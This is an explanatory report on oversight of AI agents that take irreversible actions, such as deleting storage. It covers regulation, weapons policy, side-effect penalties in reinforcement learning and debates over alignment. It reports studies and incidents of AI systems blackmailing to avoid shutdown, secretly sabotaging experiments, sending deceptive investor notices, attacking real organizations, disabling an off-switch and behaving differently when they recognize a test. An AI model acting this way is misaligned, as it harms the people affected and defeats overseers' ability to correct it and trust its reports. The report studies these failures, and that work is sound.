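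| Accountable operator | A named broker, manufacturer or car company | The developer, the company and the user may all share responsibility | The company that owns the account |

A driverless car has a much broader task than an ICD, and its surroundings are harder to measure. Waymo compensates with data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving and a human crash rate to compare against. Most companies don't know how often their engineers delete the wrong disk, so they can't tell whether an agent does better.

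Fixed software matters because testing applies to a particular version. Knight's router had worked for years before a faulty update. An agent's developer can replace the model without the company changing its own code, so the storage agent's evidence plan requires retesting after each replacement.

When people cite these machines as precedents, the condition they most easily overlook is how much harm a delay would do. Approval would come too late for a patient whose heart has stopped pumping, so letting even a flawed machine act can be better than asking first. The storage agent can wait a day for the finance team, and the delay costs little more than a dollar. The precedents therefore support the agent that blocks an intruder's account at three in the morning better than they support the storage agent.

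A general-purpose agent with access to email, payments and live databases does not meet most of the five conditions. A narrowly confined agent can have a fixed version, one task and an accountable owner. Its environment is usually its weakest point, because the information needed to judge whether an action is right may not be in any record the agent can read.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

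The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements for human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some safety components of products. An agent that cleans up a company's storage would probably not be considered high-risk.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The people in charge must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.

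For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand. A stop button and the power to reverse a decision help when an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, but neither can recover deleted data. A regulator could argue that only prior approval matches the risk of an irreversible action, although this isn't explicit in the text.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

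These oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in the listed areas of use, and to August 2, 2028, for those connected to regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Replacing an agent's model might well count as a significant change. If it does, few commercial agents would stay exempt for long.

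### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It binds the department but not other governments or private companies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international discussions have no agreed definition of such weapons.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets requirements for autonomous weapons but prohibits no particular weapon, the official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense when the department issued the current version that January. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't necessarily mean that someone approves each attack. A commander may use judgment in choosing where, when and against what to activate a weapon,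 which resembles authorizing a class of actions.

The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for specific exemptions, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who authorize or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

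A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered a revision of the guardrails on military AI that Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) describes as sweeping. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the department had 90 days to update the directive and must review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions. The 2023 version applies until the department replaces it.

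CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. The same question arises with office agents. If an agent chooses which disks to delete and an ordinary script deletes them, a rule that covers only the script does not cover the important decision, which is what to delete.

Governments have been stricter about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty enforces these political commitments. A nuclear warning, like a failing heart, may leave only minutes to respond.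 But nobody can run a trial to measure how often a machine would launch by mistake, and a single mistake could kill millions of people.

### Official guidance and developers' instructions

Some official guidance directly addresses irreversible actions by AI agents. Singapore's framework, for example, advises requiring approval before an agent deletes a database. The framework is voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to follow this advice unless another rule or a contract requires it.

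AI developers also write instructions for their own models. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It says Claude should reduce these delays by asking questions while it keeps working, or by making its choices clear and reversible. But it calls for special caution before destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works autonomously, and because a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time just before such an action.

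Similarly, a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should prefer steps that are easy to undo, because an agent's work may have side effects that the user doesn't want or can't reverse. For example, the model should make sure that backups exist before it reformats a drive. If it can't avoid significant side effects, it should generally check with the user first.

Both documents fit the decision rule well because they call for weighing the burden of asking against the harm from a mistake. But they leave the model to recognize which actions are destructive, and in tests such as AgentAbstain, models often continued after a clear warning sign. No law requires a model to follow these documents. For a company that uses the model, the instructions are more like Knight's $2 million account limit than a control that rejects the order. They may make a wrong deletion less likely, but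 the company still needs software that blocks the deletion of any volume without a snapshot.

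## What can alignment research show about how an agent will behave?

Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct their models to be careful before destructive actions. Alignment researchers try to establish whether a model will follow such an instruction in situations its developer never tested. Some earlier work uses the training reward instead of written instructions, giving an agent less reward if it causes lasting damage.

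### Penalties for side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that earns its reward for crossing a room quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent breaks it. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

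task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the agent has changed the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that change counts. With a suitable β, the agent still breaks the eggs but walks around the vase, which takes only a little longer.

Their measure of change is called relative reachability. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x of the world to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually smaller the more steps the agent needs. Then

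d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The agent therefore pays for every state it has made harder to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it later. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can restore the exact starting state, fails here because the agent can't restore that state after either push. Both pushes get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route.

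Relative reachability penalizes an action by the share of possible states it puts out of reach, so it gives pushing right and pushing down different penalties. If the board had 100 possible states, and pushing right put 5 of them out of reach while pushing down put 60, the penalties would be 0.05 and 0.60. In the tests, agents with this penalty took the longer route.

Deleting a storage volume without a backup makes every state that contains its data unreachable. An agent with this penalty would be less likely to delete the volume, or would take a snapshot first. But the penalty would be about the same for the finance team's disk as for an abandoned one, because it depends on what the agent can no longer restore, not on what people need. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning the weights from human feedback, but somebody would still have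 to know what is on the disk.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method, attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a set of extra goals besides its task, and keeps track of how well it could pursue each of them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward it could collect toward extra goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing:

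penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Q_i(s, nothing)

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The designers don't know exactly what the right goal is, but an action that ruins many different goals probably ruins the right one too.

Suppose the storage agent has three extra goals: closing the books, keeping the servers running and freeing up space. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Deleting the finance team's disk lowers the first to 0, leaves the second at 10 and raises the third to 11. These changes add up to a penalty of 11, or 0.37 after dividing by 30, the goals' total value if the agent does nothing. If the deletion earns a task reward of 1, the agent deletes the disk unless λ is above about 2.7. Without the goal of closing the books, λ would have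 to be above 20 to prevent the deletion.

In the gridworlds, five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects, probably because almost any goal on a small board depends on being able to move around it. Few goals in a company depend on one disk that the finance team attaches once a quarter, so a random set would probably include none that do. Another problem is that with λ above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and the agent's chance to pursue any other goal.

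### Choosing a baseline

Both penalties compare the world with a baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline gives the agent a bad incentive:

| Baseline | Bad incentive | In the storage account |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | To prevent changes that other people make | The agent restores disks that colleagues meant to delete |
| The world if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work | The agent saves a disk from a faulty script, collects its reward, then deletes the disk |
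| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | To ignore damage that would also follow from doing nothing | The agent freely deletes a disk that a script is due to delete tonight, though somebody might have stopped the script |

Krakovna and colleagues built gridworlds that show the first two. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent that compares everything with the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. An agent using the second baseline collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

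The third baseline avoided both problems and did best overall, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can miss some side effects. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

This baseline also misses delayed damage unless the agent looks ahead. For example, an agent that shortens the recycle bin's retention period destroys nothing right away. The remedy is to predict what would happen later with the action and without it, and compare the two. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent looked only one step ahead, and it failed a test by disabling its own off-switch. It did so because the penalty counted only one step of the difference between staying on and being off.

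*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to judge an agent's performance against a different reference point, the results of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

For the storage agent, that would be the record of an engineer who decides about every volume herself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that such a value is for evaluating how well an agent did, while the baselines in the table are meant to restrain the agent.

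### From gridworlds to language models

The exact form of relative reachability doesn't work outside gridworlds, because it requires comparing every pair of possible states. An account with 1,000 volumes, each either kept or deleted, has about 10^301 states.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects instead of training the agents to avoid them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to such agents. It replaces the extra goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks, and each overseer scores every action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and those for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system picks the action that maximizes value to the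 agent minus λ times the penalty.

Overman and Bayati also adjust λ during use. Here α is the rate of violations the user will accept. Each violation raises λ in proportion to 1 − α, and each clean action lowers it in proportion to α. At a target of 1%, it takes 99 clean actions to offset one violation. They prove that if the cautious default is safe, this keeps the long-run rate of violations within the target, even when an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the measured rates came close to the targets, and weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned.

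The guarantee covers an average, so it suits frequent, minor violations better than a single severe one, such as the loss of a database. The system becomes more cautious only after somebody reports a violation, which in the case of the finance team's disk would happen on day ninety.

### Training on examples and principles

Developers of language models mostly teach caution in other ways. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, they train it on examples of good responses and then use reinforcement learning, with scores based on people's preferences or on written principles. Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how far this training carries over to new situations.

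In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The model did not fully apply what it had learned about behaving well in conversation when it acted as an agent.

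They then tried to close the gap in an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4. Before the training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

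A different set of examples did equally well with a small fraction of the data. In these, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so it never has to resist a temptation itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original test. But a low score doesn't guarantee good behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can hide a problem without solving it.

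Many rules can fit the same training examples, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned. A model that has learned to refuse blackmail may have learned not to harm people, or only to behave well in stories about an AI that faces a shutdown. Both rules earn a perfect score in training. An agent that always asked before deleting a database in training may have learned to protect data, or to ask whenever a command contains the word "delete". The difference would appear only with a command that destroys data without using that word.

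It may be especially hard to teach an agent to ask clarifying questions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, no trained version of an agent learned to ask which contact the user meant when new tasks left this unclear.

### New scenarios, new failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehavior in new scenarios, using an AI auditor that plays out a simulated job with the model under test. They report four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence what happens later, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. The study shows that other kinds of misbehavior remained after blackmail was removed. None of the four failures is blackmail, so the study doesn't show that blackmail came back.

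In one scenario, an AI company is about to run an experiment that the model has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11. Five Claude models blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs, but they told the team and never hid anything. Disclosure is better than secrecy, but telling the team afterward would help little if the unauthorized step were a deletion.

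In another scenario, a company founder asks GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they will receive, and the messages can't be taken back once sent. In one run, the model sent 11 investors notices with a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and that concealed a payment to the founder. In another run, it identified the problem and refused. A company that had seen only the second run would have wrongly concluded that the model could be relied on to refuse.

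These rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adapted them to particular models. A rate of zero is also weak evidence, since a model that committed no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still do it up to 14% of the time. Failures have also occurred outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues mention a real agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

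### Predicting behavior before release

Developers can make their tests more representative by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes an older model's last answer from past conversations and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then counts how often the replacements show any of 20 kinds of undesired behavior. It analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predictions with what happened after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

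The method can also cover agents. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and had another model simulate the tools so that the agent under test couldn't affect live systems. With enough information about the original session, the simulated sessions became almost impossible to distinguish from real ones.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit is more restrictive for rare actions. If one message in 1,000 leads an agent to delete a storage volume, the method can't measure an error rate below 1 in 200 deletions. The storage agent's original threshold, one wrong deletion in 50,000, is 250 times lower. Larger samples would help, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

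The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Users may hand a more capable model work they previously did themselves, including deletions. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to tests designed to find rare, severe failures.

### When a model recognizes a test

Tests that look for severe failures are often artificial, and models can often distinguish them from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labeled nearly all conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those from the simulated deployment. This evaluation awareness matters because a model may behave better in a test it recognizes than in real use.

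Good test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A company choosing a storage agent would want to see this improvement. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

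Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. At high reasoning effort, 41.1% of samples showed signs of evaluation awareness, according to Forkast. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, because of this awareness, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. The true rate of awareness may be higher, since the model writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

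Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behavior, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12, and in 4 of the other 8. This is too few runs to show an effect in either direction. But a model that thinks the scenario isn't real may also have less reason to be careful.

### When a model mistakes reality for a test

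In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models took harmful actions against real organizations during security exercises before release. An outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a configuration error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined three of the incidents in depth and found that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real.

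The clearest case is Claude Mythos 5, which could recognize evidence that it was working on real systems but rarely did so during the task. Anthropic showed the evidence from the session piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

The model's stated beliefs also had little influence on what it did. Anthropic replayed the session from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped that plan every time, and the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

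The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and misread the results. It stopped when it finally realized its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

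An agent that cleans up storage could make the same kind of mistake. If someone tells it that an account is only for testing, it may interpret a billing record that names the finance team as realistic test data.

Anthropic also measured how long a reminder remains effective. When a user's message restated which systems the task covered, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if that message was the last thing it had read. This fell to 55% with one step in between and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule given at the start of a long clean-up may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches the finance team's disk. It would be better for the software to repeat the rule just before each deletion, although Mythos 5 continued in 10% of replays even when it had just read the reminder.

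Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. None of them had given a model a task with no permitted solution in a setting with mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is unclear what they would do in a real setting.

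The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and found no attempt to hide it and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. The absence of hidden goals is only partly reassuring for irreversible actions, because a model can do permanent harm by pursuing its assigned task recklessly.

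### What interpretability can confirm

Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says.

Anthropic analyzed the incidents with two tools that work on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool describes the activations in ordinary language, but parts of the description can be made up. The other scores how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word, so it can detect only single words. When both indicate the same concept, Anthropic treats this as meaningful evidence that the model was representing it at that moment.

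The tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes expressed more confidence about the simulation than its internal state indicated, but Anthropic did not find that the model knowingly lied. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than these tools, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But both can be unreliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to a follow-up question, and in 27% when the question came with an assurance that its operators wouldn't read the reply. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the incident because it relied on the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated.

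Researchers who find a concept inside a model still have to test whether it caused a decision. They do this by changing something and seeing whether the action changes, as Anthropic did with its edited replays. The replays show what tends to influence the model across many attempts, but they can't prove why it acted as it did on a particular occasion.

Suppose the storage agent has proposed deleting the finance team's disk, and an interpretability tool finds the concept of another team in the agent's activations. This would be a good reason to stop and ask, because the agent may have noticed that somebody else owns the disk. But it may only have read the word "team" in a label. If the tool finds nothing, the agent may never have considered another owner, or it may have done so without the tool detecting it.

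## Why do practitioners disagree about whether alignment is far enough along?

Two alignment researchers drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence in late 2025. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, explained why he was still very worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Both thought that current models were fairly well aligned, but they disagreed about what would happen as models became more capable.

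### Two worries that people often merge

One worry is that today's agents misjudge ordinary tasks, for example by deleting the finance team's disk because nobody has attached it for forty days. The other is that future agents, more capable than the people overseeing them, will pursue aims of their own and hide it.

Making an agent loyal and preventing its mistakes are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. A perfectly loyal agent can still delete a disk the finance team will need, because it doesn't know the team's calendar. A clean record of managing disks also offers little protection against an agent with its own aims, since such an agent would have no reason to misbehave over a disk.

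The distinction between recklessness and misaligned goals matters when people explain an incident. After Claude models broke into real organizations' systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back. Anthropic's own assessment had found that the models were reckless but had no hidden goal, so the absence of misaligned goals did not clear them.

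### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk grows as people cede more control to agents. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. They consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. At a middle level, for example, an inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool, and its errors compound over many steps. At the highest level, an agent could write code that gets around the limits its developers set. Mitchell and colleagues therefore favor semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

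Mitchell and colleagues show that risk rises with autonomy, but not that the risk outweighs the benefits. They say some benefits rise too, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities. They drew on research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

Their definition also fits irreversible actions poorly. The storage agent only has to call an existing delete command in a loop, which places it one level below full autonomy. A ban on full autonomy would therefore still let the storage agent delete the finance team's disk, but could rule out an agent that writes and runs harmless code on a disposable test machine.

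Their historical example is more useful. In 1980, US computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They had a second source of information as well as the power to stop the response. An engineer who reads only the agent's note that a disk is "orphaned, safe to delete" can stop the deletion but has no second source to check the note against.

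*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. The paper defines a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. It gives 12 arguments against building one, including the risks of extinction, deception, security flaws and job losses. The storage agent would not be fully autonomous by this definition even if nobody approved its deletions, because the engineer gave it its objective.

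Some of the 12 arguments are weaker than others. The paper cites a rise in AI incidents reported in the press, which starting in early 2023 went from under 100 to over 600. But far more people were using AI by then, so the count is a poor measure of the risk per use. The paper also warns that people trust AI too readily, which is a reason for oversight but also a reason to doubt that the overseers will notice mistakes.

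Adewumi and colleagues also respond to six objections, including the objection that humans are a bottleneck to progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their autonomy. This is a serious point about what people would lose, but it doesn't address the harm that delay can cause, for example to a patient who needs a defibrillator shock within minutes.

### Alignment on "easy mode"

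Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks highly of current models and would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. But he worries that developers have solved only the easy version of the alignment problem. People can still read what a current model did and decide whether it was wrong, which tells developers what to correct. If a model's work becomes too complex for anyone to check, developers will no longer know what to correct.

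Hubinger also describes three ways in which a model could become misaligned, with his estimate from early 2024 of the chance that each would be catastrophic:

- Learning to predict text could produce a misaligned model by itself (5–10%). He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models have not shown the problem.
- Later training could bring out a misaligned character that the model learned from text (10–15%). This has happened, but so far the characters have been easy to detect.
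- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world could produce agents with goals of their own (20–25%).

The third worries him most. Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business for years, rewarding it for acquiring money and influence and for staying in operation. If the model comes to pursue these things for their own sake, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes its goals. It then earns full reward, and there is no bad behavior for the training to correct.

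Developers had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote, so neither side had much evidence. The percentages are one expert's judgment, but he lowered the first when the evidence went against it, which is some reason to take the others seriously.

Leike (2026), also an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment is not solved* that overseeing systems smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and he describes current work as alignment "on easy mode". But he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better than the Claude models released that May, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

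He also thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They would need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Alignment researchers could check the model's work because it is in their own field. The model would then work out how to align its more capable successors.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Leike notes that rates of blackmail and similar behavior have been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, that model had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar ones. He also acknowledges little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, and alignment research is one of them. He suggests ways around this, such as letting models try many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

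A commenter on Leike's essay argues that science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Having three copies of an agent vote on each deletion has the same weakness.

There is also no agreed point at which a model would be ready. The alignment researchers Transformer asked for *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no standard test for letting a model do safety research independently. One of them, Seth Herd, said that good behavior in limited assistant roles is very little evidence of how more capable models will behave when they work independently.

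### Is alignment improving fast enough?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who researches alignment, argues that the speed of improvement matters as much as its direction. The graphs are "fake" because he drew them from intuition. He thinks models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. They are still vulnerable to attacks, can be dishonest and can exploit flaws in their training rewards, and they are far less reliable than high-stakes uses require.

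For example, if the storage agent's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 but the company gives it ten times as many volumes to judge, it will delete five times as many volumes by mistake.

Barak disagrees that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over alignment research. He expects the work to need many rounds of experiments, while companies keep giving AI more consequential jobs. But he is encouraged that models rarely scheme or collude, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. He doubts that a pause in AI development is feasible or that governments would use the time well.

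Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sets a much higher standard. Transformer quotes him as saying that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to bring its risks down to the level people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. He thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation.

The exact factor depends on today's risk, which people can estimate but not measure. If the risk of extinction were 10%, making AI a million times safer would reduce it to 1 in 10 million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of human extinction. Meeting Russell's standard would therefore require another kind of argument, such as a proof or a detailed analysis of the design.

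Other researchers are less pessimistic, but their estimates don't weaken his point much. In January 2026, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even without further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Both estimates are still hundreds of thousands of times higher than 1 in 10 million.

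### The case for relying on current methods

Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the evidence no longer fits the older fear that training would produce ruthless machines with alien goals. Models learn from human writing what people consider good and bad, and further training has mostly made them better at following their developers' intentions. Their written reasoning has been largely honest. Developers can also use each aligned model to help supervise the next.

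He cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and it didn't learn to fool the detector.

In a well-known test, an AI trader under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade on inside information and then covered it up. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted this, because it almost never made the trade when its instructions strongly discouraged it. If he is right, the model was trying to please its managers and had no hostile aim. That is less reassuring for irreversible actions, because an agent that guesses at unspoken wishes can also guess that an engineer who wants lower storage costs wouldn't mind losing an old disk.

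His argument from honest written reasoning has weakened since he wrote it, because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their steps. He says he is not fully convinced and that developers should keep watching for warning signs.

People who favor delegation make the more practical argument that approval by a person is often worse than automation. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than the testers did. A company that waits for approval on every step also gets less work done, and sometimes the delay itself causes permanent harm, as when an intruder is copying customer records.

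This is a good objection to routine approval prompts. But the classifier is also a form of oversight, and it still missed 11% of obviously dangerous commands. The experiment supports replacing an inattentive reviewer with a better one, but it doesn't show that an agent can go without a reviewer or bear on agents with aims of their own.

### Can developers keep learning from failures?

Much of Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on developers being able to get alignment wrong repeatedly, survive the failures and learn from them, Transformer reports. He argues that no single new model will be powerful enough to take control, because progress is smooth and training a new model takes so much money and time. Developers can therefore, he thinks, observe each failure and fix it in the next version. Leike also expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime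 critic of AI development, fears there won't be enough time for this gradual correction.

The deletion at PocketOS shows how correction can work, because Railway then added a delay that also protects its other customers. Even if the data had been permanently lost, the rest of the industry could have learned from the incident.

This is less comforting for the first company to lose its data, because what other companies learn won't restore it. The argument also depends on somebody noticing the failure before it spreads. If a thousand companies use the same model to clean up storage, they may all delete their quarterly disks in the same week, and the first finance team to notice will be too late to warn the others.

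Repeated correction fails when society can't absorb a single error. Suppose an agent at an AI company publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Strangers copy the file within minutes. The company can prevent its next agent from doing this, but nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose a new kind of agent has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in its first year, and developers halve that risk every year. The chance of a disaster at some point is then about 10%, and about half of that risk falls in the first year, before anyone has had time to learn. A company might accept this if the disaster is losing a database worth $500,000, because the average loss is about $50,000. But if society can't recover from the disaster, later improvements can't make up for one that happens in the first year.

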